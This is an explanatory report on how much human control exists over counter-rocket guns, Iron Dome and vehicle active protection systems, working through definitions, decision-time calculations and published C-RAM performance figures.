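# Automatic engagement in counter-rocket, counter-mortar and vehicle active protection systems

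## What these systems are and how human control over them is described

Counter-rocket guns, rocket-intercepting missile batteries and vehicle active protection systems are defensive weapons that find a munition in flight and destroy it before it reaches its target. The munitions arrive so quickly that all of these systems leave part of the aiming and firing to a computer. The computer's share varies considerably, with some crews approving each shot and others able only to stop the firing. On a tank, the shot is normally over before anyone could approve or stop it.

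In March 2011, an Israeli protection system called Trophy destroyed an anti-tank rocket flying at an Israeli Merkava tank near the border with the Gaza Strip. The system's radar detected the rocket, a computer calculated that it would hit the tank, and a launcher on the tank fired a blast into the rocket's path. The system fired without an order from the crew, who had no time to give one.

C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, protects military bases. The US version is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun, a land model of the Phalanx gun that the US Navy uses as a last defence against missiles. Both provide point defence, which means they guard one place against incoming weapons. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) note that the land gun engages only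 incoming projectiles, while the ship's gun can also fire at fast attack boats. They attribute this to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing. Air defence weapons of this family generally have one mode in which a person must approve the shot and another in which a person can only stop it.

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, covers a much larger area, such as a city or a stretch of border, and intercepts rockets with guided missiles. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, which determines whether a missile is worth launching. Here too the crew may have to approve a launch or may only supervise. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the choice of mode depends on the kind of threat, how imminent it is and the circumstances of the operation.

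An active protection system (APS) is mounted on a vehicle and defends only that vehicle against anti-tank missiles and rockets. Soft-kill systems jam or mislead the incoming weapon. Hard-kill systems such as Trophy strike it physically, with a small rocket or a shotgun-like blast. Knocking the missile off its angle of approach or setting off its warhead too early may be enough to save the armour. Once the crew has switched on a hard-kill system, it fires without approval. The crew can shut it down, but not in time to prevent a particular shot.

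### Origins

Radar-directed automatic fire dates from the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT developed the Mark 56. Boulanin and Verbruggen count it as the first automatic air defence system and find that the operating principle has stayed the same since then, although radars and fire-control computers have improved enormously.

The Soviet Union fielded the first active protection system, Drozd, but sources disagree about when. The oldest system in the SIPRI data dates from 1978, whereas *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives 1983 for Drozd. Drozd protected only a 60-degree arc in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to cover other directions. Phalanx entered service at sea in 1980.

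The US military adapted the naval gun for use on land in 2004–05 to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar bombs. Interest in protecting vehicles grew in the same period, as guided anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades spread to armed groups. Scharre and Horowitz date Trophy's introduction to 2007, but its first interception in service was near Gaza in March 2011. Iron Dome shot down its first rocket the following month.

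### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one act of firing at one target, from the decision to the result. All three kinds of system go through much the same steps before and during an engagement.

1. Detect. A radar picks up a moving object. Some vehicle systems use infrared or ultraviolet sensors as well, or instead.
2. Track. Repeated measurements give the object's speed and path, and the computer projects the path forward.
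3. Classify. Software compares speed and path with limits that people set beforehand. Phalanx applies three tests: whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the defended point if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed falls within a set band. Operators can adjust the band by hand.
4. Decide. If several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them. A close-in gun generally takes the most imminent one, while Iron Dome's ranking turns on where each rocket will land. Then comes the commitment to fire, and this is where a human may stand.
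5. Fire. The system launches its missile, bullets or charge at the calculated moment.
6. Assess. The sensors show whether the threat is still coming, and the system or its crew fires again or turns to the next one.

The third step includes some safeguards against shooting at the wrong aircraft. Units enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into the system and mark zones where it is safe to fire. Larger missile defences often have equipment that sends a radio challenge to an approaching aircraft, but close-in guns seldom do. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, though the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile.

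People also exercise control well before the fourth step, when they choose where to put the weapon, set its limits and decide when to turn it on. In automatic mode, most human control comes from these earlier choices, because the computer then fires at whatever meets the criteria. The usual terms for human control describe only what a person does between classification and firing.

### In, on and out of the loop

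The "loop" is this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the system fires, as when the crew of a Patriot air defence battery authorises a launch. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a Phalanx in automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop individual engagements. The standard example is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches a wide area and dives into any enemy radar that matches its criteria, so whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

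"Automatic" and "autonomous" are more confusing, because writers use them on two different scales. One scale measures how complex the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz describe a common usage in which "automatic" means a simple mechanical response, like that of a trip wire, "automated" means a more elaborate system that follows rules, and "autonomous" means a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from its code. Interceptor systems are low on this scale because their software checks a track against preset numbers and does not learn in the field. Under the UK's stricter definition, which Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduce, a system is "autonomous" only if it can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no C-RAM gun comes close to doing.

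The Pentagon uses the other scale, which measures what is left for a person to do. Its policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), formally DoD Directive 3000.09 and usually called "the Directive", which first appeared in 2012. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of Congress.) The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) says the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and only secondarily on how sophisticated the technology is, so a crude machine can qualify as an autonomous weapon when a more sophisticated one does not.

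| Class in the Directive | Who selects the target | Nearest loop term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those | In the loop | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon selects and engages targets while an operator can intervene and end the engagement | On the loop | Phalanx in automatic mode |
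| Autonomous weapon system | The weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Out of the loop, if nobody supervises | Harpy |

The Directive's glossary classifies supervised weapons as one type of autonomous weapon, so a gun that shoots down mortar bombs in automatic mode belongs to the same broad category as Harpy. However, the Directive exempts most supervised defences of this kind from its top-level review.

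Under the Directive, the Pentagon cannot avoid the label by arguing that the operator "selected" all incoming rockets when switching the gun on. A specific target group has to be a discrete set, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft. "Anything fast that is heading for the base" is a general class of targets, which does not qualify.

Active protection systems fit the scheme least well. A supervised weapon is defined as one whose operator can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Scharre and Horowitz place vehicle systems on the loop, but concede that defences this fast may leave a person unable to prevent a wrong engagement, only the next one. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the time frame as too short for a human to authorise or supervise the engagement at all. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, concluded in 2013 that where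 a supervisor cannot realistically use the power to override, humans are in practice out of the loop. "On the loop" fairly describes a Trophy crew's authority over the system during a patrol, but poorly describes their control over any single shot.

### Why a switch setting changes the class

Many air defence systems offer both modes with the same radar, software and interceptors. Only the condition attached to the fourth step changes. In one mode, the system fires at a target that meets the criteria only if the operator consents, while in the other it fires unless the operator aborts. A crew that switches from the first mode to the second during a heavy barrage moves from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", and its weapon then behaves as an operator-supervised autonomous system rather than a semi-autonomous one.

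For approval, the Directive classifies a weapon by its most automatic setting. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, and a weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. Switching modes therefore changes how the crew uses the weapon but not its status in the acquisition process.

Standing orders can have the same effect as a switch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. According to the article, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. An outsider could not tell from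 the hardware which description was right. The definitions may also change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive by early September 2026. This section uses the wording of the 2023 text.

### How common automatic modes are

Two counts from about a decade ago give a rough idea, and they measure different things.

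For the CNAS count of February 2015, Scharre and Horowitz used public sources, mainly manufacturers' pages, official fact sheets and the defence press, to list the operators of selected systems with a human-supervised automatic mode. They found that at least 30 countries "employ or have in development" at least one. Elsewhere in the paper they write that 30 nations "operate" such weapons, a stronger claim than the list supports, since it includes unfinished systems. But the list probably omits some users. For example, they count 25 navies using Phalanx but name only 16.

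SIPRI's data run to April 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded 381 military systems with some autonomous function, deployed or under development in 12 countries, and they say openly that the collection is not comprehensive. In 154 of the systems, autonomy supported at least part of the targeting process:

- 49 could engage a target without a person's direct involvement, most of them defences against incoming projectiles.
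- 50 only advised a human operator, who kept the decision to fire.
- 31 advised an operator but might also have been able to fire unaided. The public record did not settle it, and most of these were air defence systems.
- 24 were surveillance systems, all but one of them known to be unarmed.

Between 49 and 80 systems in the sample could fire by themselves, and much of the uncertainty concerns the kind of weapon this report covers.

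The same study found "automatic" air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. SIPRI counted a much wider range of systems than CNAS did, including old long-range missile batteries such as the Soviet S-75 of 1957, and the caption to its map widens the category to "automatic" or "semi-automatic" systems. The difference between its figure and the CNAS figure of 30 therefore cannot be read as two years of growth. Both figures count countries that own or are developing a type of equipment, and neither measures how often crews turned the automatic mode on.

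Active protection systems were far rarer. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 hard-kill models, all designed to carry out the whole sequence from detection to firing without human involvement. Seven were in use, three were still in development, six had been completed but not formally acquired by any military, and one had been retired. There were clear reports of combat use only for Israel and Russia.

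## How much time there is to decide

Whether a person can approve a shot depends mostly on time. A radar detects an incoming weapon at one distance, and an interceptor (the missile, shell or charge fired at it) has to meet it at a shorter one. The person has only the time the weapon takes to travel between those two distances, minus the time needed for tracking and for the interceptor's flight.

### The time budget

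For one incoming weapon, the time left for a decision is

W = (D − d)/v − t_track − t_int

- W is the decision window, in seconds.
- D is the distance from the defended place at which the sensor first detects the weapon, in metres.
- d is the distance from the defended place at which the interceptor must meet the weapon, in metres.
- v is the speed at which the weapon closes on the defended place, in metres per second.
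- t_track is the time the system needs to turn a first detection into a track good enough to aim at.
- t_int is the time from the order to fire until the interceptor reaches the meeting point.

If W is negative, even a fully automatic system fires too late.

Engineers who design vehicle protection use the same arithmetic but don't include time for a human decision. In *Required Capabilities of a High-Explosive Projectile for Active Protection Systems*, Bogdanov and Chabane (2021) add up the system's preparation time, the interceptor's flight time and the flight time of its fragments. The interception works only if this total does not exceed the incoming missile's flight time to the meeting point. A human decision adds to the total, and W is the most time that decision can take without making the interception too late.

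When the defender has some choice over where to intercept, delay brings the interception closer to the defender. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, give an example in which a defender detects a missile at 56 km, waits 10 seconds and launches an interceptor that flies at the speed of sound (Mach 1). If the attacking missile also flies at Mach 1, the two meet 26 km out. At Mach 3, the attacker covers more than 10 km during the wait, and they meet only 11 km out. Each further second of delay would bring the Mach 3 interception about 260 metres closer.

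A longer wait can also improve the decision. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), which examines attempts to hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning, compares having no decision time with having 30 seconds. Waiting 30 seconds restricts where an interception can happen. But by then the first stage of a solid-fuel missile has burned out, so the defenders know which type of missile they face and can better estimate its path.

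### A grenade fired at a tank

Bogdanov and Chabane give top speeds of 250 m/s for modern rocket-propelled grenades and 400 m/s for guided anti-tank missiles. Pakistan Ordnance Factories' data sheet *Rockets* lists a maximum of 300 m/s for the manufacturer's version of the RPG-7, a widely used shoulder-fired weapon. According to Bogdanov and Chabane, most vehicle systems reliably detect and track a projectile at 50 to 100 metres, so D is 100 at best for a grenade fired from 100 metres. In their calculations, the meeting point is 15 metres from the vehicle.

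At 250 m/s, the grenade takes (100 − 15)/250 = 0.34 seconds to reach that point. An interceptor launched at 175 m/s, the minimum in the design, takes 0.09 seconds to cover its 15 metres. That leaves 0.25 seconds before subtracting any time for tracking. If the grenade travels at 300 m/s, 0.20 seconds remain. Both 250 and 300 m/s are top speeds, which a grenade takes time to reach, but even an average of 200 m/s would leave only 0.34 seconds.

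Tracking probably takes most of this time. Below the Turret Ring's *hardkill aps overview* (2017), a post on an unofficial blog about armoured vehicles, reports that German Army experts put Trophy's reaction time at 300 to 350 milliseconds and that Trophy intercepts its targets 10 to 30 metres from the vehicle. If the estimate covers everything from detection to interception, Trophy could stop a 250 m/s grenade only if it was fired from at least roughly 85 to 100 metres away. Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022), a sales brochure, advertises protection against threats fired "at very short range" but gives no reaction time. Trophy may well be faster than the German estimate, but even with a reaction time of zero, the crew would have no more than the fraction of a second worked out above.

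A missile fired from further away gives the crew more time only if the sensor also detects it from further away. A guided missile may fly for many seconds, but if the radar first detects it at 100 metres, it reaches the interception point 0.21 seconds later. If the radar first detects it at 50 metres, that time falls to 0.0875 seconds. The interceptor's flight takes 0.086 seconds of this, which leaves the computer less than two milliseconds for all its work.

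Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a less favourable figure of 400 metres as the minimum launch distance at which a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile. A missile flying at 400 m/s covers only 120 metres in that time, so the 400 metres must include some other delay or margin.

### A mortar shell falling on a base

Mortar shells are slower and fly in a high arc. A common 81 mm mortar reaches about 5.6 km. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees stays up for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At a range of 5.6 km, the shell is in the air for 34 seconds and travels about 6.4 km along its arc, at an average of 190 m/s.

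This agrees reasonably well with figures for MANTIS, a German C-RAM system with six 35 mm guns. Fiorenza writes in *Ukraine conflict*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, that the MANTIS radar acquires a target within two seconds and provides 20 to 30 seconds' warning. At 190 m/s, 20 seconds corresponds to D = 3,800 metres along the arc.

The time left to decide depends heavily on d. *Oborožitveni sistem nevtralizacije raket, artilerijskih in minometnih izstrelkov* (Umek, 2016), a Slovenian survey of C-RAM systems, gives MANTIS a range of 3 km. An attempt to hit the shell at that distance would come too late even with no human involved. If the gun instead hits the shell at 1 km, the shell takes (3,800 − 1,000)/190 = 14.7 seconds to get there, and tracking uses two of those seconds. A full burst of 36 rounds lasts 2.2 seconds at the 1,000 rounds a minute that Fiorenza reports, and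 the last round needs about 1.2 seconds more to reach the shell, assuming it averages 800 m/s. That leaves about nine seconds to decide, or about 19 if the warning is 30 seconds.

Trying to hit the shell closer to the base leaves less time for a second burst if the first misses. There is also less time to decide when the mortar is closer. A shell fired from 1 km away flies for about 14 seconds, according to the same formula, which ignores air resistance. Even if the radar detects the shell as it leaves the tube, hitting it 500 metres out leaves roughly three seconds for a decision.

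### A rocket fired at a town

Published speeds for the rockets fired from Gaza are scarce. Middle East Transparent, a news and opinion website, gives about 1,350 miles per hour (600 m/s) for a rocket with a range of 15 miles (24 km). The source is weak, but its figure gives a cautiously short flight time. A rocket flying straight at the town at 600 m/s would take 40 seconds to cover 24 km. An unpowered projectile in airless flight needs only about 490 m/s to go that far, and takes 70 seconds.

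Umek puts Iron Dome's closest interception at 4 km. With the battery beside the town, the rocket takes (24,000 − 4,000)/600 = 33.3 seconds to reach that distance. Radars and optical sensors detect a launch, classify it and mark the threatened area on a map within seconds, according to The Times of Israel's *Behind Israel’s rocket warnings, an alarmingly complex system*. Assuming these steps take five seconds and an interceptor averaging 600 m/s takes 6.7 seconds to fly 4 km, about 22 seconds remain to decide.

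| | Grenade at a tank | Mortar shell at a base | Rocket at a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance D | 100 m | 3,800 m | 24,000 m |
| Meeting distance d | 15 m | 1,000 m | 4,000 m |
| Closing speed v | 250 m/s | 190 m/s | 600 m/s |
| Time to meeting point (D − d)/v | 0.34 s | 14.7 s | 33.3 s |
| Tracking time t_track | 0 s (best case) | 2 s | 5 s |
| Interceptor time t_int | 0.09 s | 3.4 s | 6.7 s |
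| Decision window W | 0.25 s at most | about 9 s | about 22 s |

For rockets, the time to decide varies greatly with distance. The German broadcaster DW reports that Israelis have 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter after the siren starts, depending on how far they live from Gaza. If the siren sounds as soon as the track is ready, these warning times leave less than two seconds to decide on a rocket headed for the nearest towns and more than a minute for the furthest. This range is consistent with HowStuffWorks' *How Israel's Iron Dome Defense System Works*, in which an analyst describes the whole engagement as taking "seconds to minutes".

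StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2012) states that Iron Dome needs about 15 seconds to detect and identify a target and fire, and that rockets hit towns up to 13 km from the border in less time than that. The claim about flight times is hard to believe for the more distant towns, because a rocket would have to average nearly 870 m/s to cover 13 km in 15 seconds. If Iron Dome does need 15 seconds, the 22-second window in the table shrinks to about 12 seconds. It shrinks less if the 15 seconds already include an operator's decision.

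### How long a human decision takes

Simple reaction time is the time a person needs to respond to a single expected signal. Woods and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time*, tested 1,469 people aged 18 to 65, who pressed a button whenever a pattern appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays, and it rose by about half a millisecond with each year of age.

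People take longer to react when they have to choose between responses. In 1885, the German psychologist Julius Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and press the one that matched a numeral. They took 187 milliseconds on average when only one numeral was possible, 316 with two, 434 with four and 622 with ten. The British psychologist William Hick showed in 1952 that reaction times like these are roughly b × log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of equally likely alternatives and b is a constant, about 0.19 seconds for Merkel's data.

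A tank crew facing the grenade has at most 0.25 seconds to react. A person who is only waiting for a light, with a finger already on the button, needs nearly that long to press it, and choosing between "fire" and "hold fire" would take too long. Real crews are also driving, searching for targets and talking on the radio.

Operators of C-RAM guns and Iron Dome have to read a track on a display, compare it with what they know about friendly aircraft in the area, and judge whether it is hostile. This is harder than pressing a key in a laboratory test, so laboratory reaction times set only a lower limit, and the best guide is the time that working systems and engineers allow. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Rapier, a British air defence missile, takes six seconds from detection to launch, including every step in between. Boord and Hoffman give an example with 10 seconds between detection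 and launch. *Space-based Missile Defense* allows 30 seconds for the decision alone, but that decision is about a far larger weapon. None of these figures comes from timing a person at a C-RAM or Iron Dome console. Two seconds seems plausible for confirming a track that the computer has already classified, and 10 for examining it with some care.

By that standard, the nine-second mortar window is long enough for a quick confirmation but barely long enough for a careful one, while the 22-second rocket window is long enough for either. Operators do confirm engagements in practice. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, an article from the US Army's Fort Sill, describes a human operator "certifying the target" before the gun fires, and Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, profiles young officers who approve Iron Dome launches with only seconds to decide.

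Having enough time does not guarantee a correct decision. When the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its crew had minutes to decide. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, who were under stress and already expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them.

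### Many weapons at once

All of this assumes one incoming weapon. In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive together than people can handle one by one. Suppose each decision takes s seconds, every window lasts W seconds, and k operators divide the tracks so that none is examined twice. Each operator can complete ⌊W/s⌋ decisions (W/s rounded down to a whole number) before the windows close, so together they can approve at most k⌊W/s⌋ shots.

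In May 2021, militants in Gaza fired as many as 130 rockets in a single attack, according to CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. If all 130 arrived together and each needed an interceptor, a window of 20 seconds would give these results:

| Time per decision s | Shots one operator can approve | Operators needed for 130 shots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10 | 13 |
| 5 s | 4 | 33 |
| 10 s | 2 | 65 |

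Three operators taking five seconds over each decision could approve 12 launches, which leaves 118 rockets without one.

Iron Dome would have fewer rockets to engage, because it doesn't fire at those heading for open ground. If half of the 130 threatened nobody, 17 operators would be enough at five seconds per decision. More than one battery would probably share the work. *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists three or four launchers per battery, with up to 20 interceptors each. A single battery would therefore run out of interceptors after 60 to 80 shots, however quickly its crew approved them.

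The length of the attack matters even more than its size. If the rockets arrive evenly over T seconds, the operators have about W + T seconds between the first window opening and the last one closing, and the limit becomes k(W + T)/s. The Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom (2021) published an imagined scenario in which 70 rockets fired within 20 seconds overwhelm a battery near Jerusalem. If W is again 20 seconds and each decision takes five, approving every shot in that scenario would take nine operators, while 130 rockets spread evenly over five minutes would need only three. CEPA does not say how long the May 2021 attack lasted, so the figure of 130 is not enough by itself to show that individual approval was impossible.

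A much smaller mortar attack can also overwhelm the operators. In a long attack, k operators keep up only if k is at least r × s, where r is the number of weapons arriving per second and s is the number of seconds each decision takes. The crew of an 81 mm mortar can fire 30 rounds a minute for two minutes, so r is 0.5. If each decision takes five seconds, r × s is 2.5, so a single mortar requires three C-RAM operators.

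A crew can raise the limit to kmW/s by approving tracks in groups of m, but the operator then judges the attack as a whole instead of each object in it. Automatic mode removes the limit on firing but not on checking. A supervisor who wants to examine every track before the system fires still has W seconds and needs s seconds for each, although a single command can stop all firing.

Active protection systems leave no time for a person to approve each engagement, even against a single grenade. C-RAM crews usually have time to approve a single shot, but one mortar firing at its full rate can leave them too little time. Iron Dome's operators can approve launches one by one against scattered rockets, except perhaps when defending the towns nearest the border. Elsewhere, they lose that ability only when dozens of rockets arrive within seconds of one another.

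## Guns against rockets and mortar shells

In US Army accounts, soldiers approve C-RAM's targets before the gun fires, although it could fire without their approval. On ships, the Phalanx shoots at fast incoming objects without human permission (Defense One, 2025). For use on land, the Army connected the Phalanx to extra radars, a warning system and a command post.

### From launch to burst

The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) describes a network in which separate radars watch for the shell and alert the gun. One of them, the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, covers a full circle out to about 7.5 km. Firefinder radars, which mainly locate enemy artillery, also contribute what they detect, and Sentinel radars track aircraft. A mortar shell has no engine and normally cannot steer, so a short stretch of its path is enough to calculate where it came from and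 where it will land. Command software compares the radars' reports and confirms the track.

Sound and light signals then warn people on the base, indoors and out. The alarm goes only to the zone in danger, unless the base commander wants it everywhere. It sounds whether or not the gun is going to fire, according to *US soldiers increase base defense measures on FOB Shank* (Yarbrough, 2013), an Army report from eastern Afghanistan.

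Meanwhile, the software passes the track to the gun, which has its own search and tracking radars. These track an object closely only if it threatens the protected area. During the burst, the radar follows both the outgoing bullets and the shell, and the computer corrects the aim by the distance between them, a method engineers call closed-loop spotting.

The gun has six barrels and fires either 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute. Army Technology reported a four-second burst during a training exercise. At the higher rate, a burst of that length would use 300 rounds, the number Army Recognition's *C-RAM Centurion Phalanx* gives for a typical engagement. The 20 mm rounds contain explosive. A hit may set off the incoming shell in the air, or only damage it or knock it off course. Rounds that miss self-destruct, after about 2,000 metres according to Army Recognition.

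The launch point is useful too, because artillery or aircraft can attack it. Bloodsworth (2009), in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*, a presentation by the programme's test chief, lists a September 2005 attack on two insurgent mortar teams that C-RAM supported and that left 11 insurgents dead and five captured. The attack came before the gun's first interception, in March 2006. A platoon leader at Shank told Yarbrough that the system was "strictly defensive", which is true of the gun but not of the whole network.

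### Who approves the shot

The command post is called an engagement operations cell. Its crew is one officer, one noncommissioned officer and two junior soldiers (Meador 2020, *5-5th ADA Soldiers certify joint C-RAM training*). The gun has a separate crew, and an Army trainer told Army Technology that getting the two crews to communicate was one of the hardest parts of preparing a unit.

Two Army accounts describe what amounts to a human in the loop. In Kenney's, the operator certifies the target before the gun fires. In Yarbrough's, the cell determines whether the shell threatens people or equipment, and the gun then fires if the threat is credible. Both resemble the manual mode of the naval gun, in which the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires.

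Neither account explains exactly what the operator does at the console. Kenney mentions the certification before the alarm, so the certification may release the warning as well as the shot. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) describes the command software as doing some of the work that Yarbrough assigns to the cell, including evaluating the threat and directing engagements. The accounts are compatible if the software predicts the impact point and proposes the engagement, and a soldier then accepts or rejects it.

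A diagram in Bloodsworth's presentation lists the messages that pass between the command software and the gun. One is labelled "Fire Permit", which suggests that the gun waits for outside permission, but the label doesn't show whether a permit covers one shell or a whole attack. The Army's field manual also mentions a platoon leader seeking "engagement authorization" from the base commander. That passage is largely about finding launch points and clearing return fire, so it is poor evidence about the gun. Any such conversation would also have to take place before the attack, because a shell arrives too quickly to allow one.

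Software can also withhold fire. The programme's director, Michael Van Rassen, said that some possible engagements were "automatically aborted" because the rounds would have endangered friendly aircraft (Rider, 2008, *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*).

The evidence best supports the view that a C-RAM gun on land fires only after a person has accepted the target, and that automatic checks can still prevent the shot. It is less certain that crews can approve every target individually during a barrage. A single mortar firing at full rate could occupy three people, and a cell has only four, who also have other work to do. Crews under heavy fire presumably approve several shells at once or leave permission to fire open. With open permission, they would be on the loop, able to stop the gun but not approving each target.

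### Aircraft above and a town below

The Pentagon test office's assessment for fiscal year 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, describes the aim as hitting shells in flight "without causing collateral damage or aircraft fratricide", meaning without shooting down friendly aircraft or causing other unintended harm. These risks were usually greater at a base in Iraq than on a ship in open water, because the base had helicopters and transport aircraft overhead and often a city outside the fence.

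The crew and the software have to know where aircraft are to avoid hitting them. *Army Awards PD C-RAM for Lifesaving Efforts in Iraq* (Walker, 2010) describes how the programme office linked radars across Iraq into a shared air picture, in which an aircraft seen by several radars appears only once. The software can abort a shot by itself when it knows an aircraft is in the way, so the danger to aircraft is only part of the reason for having a person approve each target. A person is most useful when the picture is wrong, for example when an aircraft is missing from it or a track that looks like a shell is something else. *Last line of defense*, from the gun's maker, RTX, advertises control stations where operators can identify a target visually before engaging it, and an infrared camera that helps confirm threats on land. A mortar shell is small and fast, so a camera is probably more helpful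 with drones and aircraft.

Holding fire has a cost as well, because a shell that the gun ignores for the sake of a helicopter lands on the base.

The gun's own ammunition can endanger the town. The original naval rounds were made of depleted uranium, a dense metal suited to cutting through missiles, and any that missed over a city would have come down whole. The Army therefore chose rounds that self-destruct. StrategyPage reports that the fragments are generally too small to injure anyone by the time they reach the ground, and Army Recognition cites unidentified studies that found "virtually no damage".

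Both assurances assume that the self-destruct mechanism works. If, for illustration, it failed in one round out of 100, a burst of 300 that missed would drop three explosive rounds on whatever lay below. Even a very reliable fuse can therefore leave some danger when each burst contains hundreds of rounds. A person who declines to fire at a shell heading for empty ground avoids this danger altogether.

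### How automatic is MANTIS?

Germany's MANTIS (Modular, Automatic and Network-capable Targeting and Interception System) fires rounds that each release a cloud of metal pellets in front of the target. This gives it a good chance of a hit with far shorter bursts than the American C-RAM gun fires.

The word "automatic" in MANTIS's full name is poor evidence that no person approves the shot. The US Army's field manual similarly attributes "autonomous target detection and engagement" to the American gun's radar, yet in Army accounts a soldier certifies the target. Both adjectives describe what the equipment can do. It is safer to assume that MANTIS has both an approval mode and a veto-only mode, as air defence weapons of this type generally do.

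Speed does not force the Germans to leave people out either, since a single shell usually allows time for a quick confirmation. So MANTIS should not be classed as more automatic than C-RAM just because of its name, although it remains unclear whether a German operator approves each burst or can only stop the guns.

### Tests

The U.S. Army developed C-RAM quickly. In June 2004, commanders in Iraq asked for a way to destroy mortar shells, and a first demonstration followed that November at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, according to Bloodsworth's *C-RAM* (2010). The programme considered the interception function validated by April 2005. The Army's handbook entry *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011) puts the time from first funding to fielding at five months.

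The Army continued testing the system after that, and by 2017 had put it through more than 25 operational assessments, according to its budget document. Bloodsworth says that no modification reached the field without a safety confirmation and a report on its capabilities and limits.

These documents record that the system passed its tests but do not give the share of shells the gun hit. The Pentagon's test office came closest to judging its effectiveness when it called the sensing, warning and interception functions together "very effective in reducing casualties". At the time, seven bases in Iraq had the warning system but only one also had the gun, which had made its first interception that March. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from people taking cover. The same assessment described the crews' tactics as ad hoc, developed during demonstrations and in Iraq.

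### What the combat figures count

Published figures from combat and training come from people with very different access to the facts. The table includes two later attacks. Defense Daily reported the one on Kabul airport in August 2021, and *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say* (Nazeh and Rasheed, 2026) reported the one on the US embassy in Baghdad.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it counts |
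|---|---|---|
| 100 interceptions in Iraq, March 2006 to March 2008 | The programme's director, in Rider | Rockets and mortar shells successfully intercepted, with no number of attempts |
| Nearly 200 engagements in Iraq, no civilian casualties | A platoon sergeant, in Yarbrough | Occasions when the gun engaged, whether or not it hit |
| 70–80% of shells and rockets | Nobody named, in StrategyPage | Those fired within the gun's range |
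| More than 80% | An Army trainer, in Army Technology | Probability of a "kill" against a mortar shell |
| One of five rockets, Kabul | Pentagon officials, in Defense Daily | All rockets aimed at the airport |
| Two of three drones, Baghdad | A Reuters witness, in Nazeh and Rasheed | Drones that one person saw approaching the embassy |

The first figure is the most reliable, since the programme had a team that analysed every attack, including failures. Bloodsworth says that the team worked around the clock and usually finished analysing a major event within 24 hours. But the team belonged to the office that was promoting the system, and its data were classified. A hundred interceptions in two years is about one a week, and the success rate is unknown without the number of attempts. Dividing the interceptions by the 1,500 warnings that Van Rassen also reported would be wrong, because most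 bases that gave warnings had no gun. In early 2009, 15 bases had the warning system and three had the gun.

Shells counted as "intercepted" can also include some that reach the base. Yarbrough explains that the rounds are meant to disable a shell or push it off course, so that it doesn't explode even if it lands inside. Kenney describes shells detonating in the air. Both outcomes protect the people below, but someone watching from the ground might count a shell that lands without exploding as a miss.

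The percentages are weaker evidence. StrategyPage, which gave 70–80% in May 2007, wrote that the first C-RAM had gone to Iraq the previous autumn, but the Pentagon's test office dates the gun's arrival to May 2005. Army Recognition repeats both the percentage and the late date, so it probably isn't an independent source. The trainer's 80% may come from tests, but Army Technology doesn't explain how the Army measured it. Even if the gun does stop 80% of shells, at least one shell from a barrage of ten would get through about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming each interception is independent.

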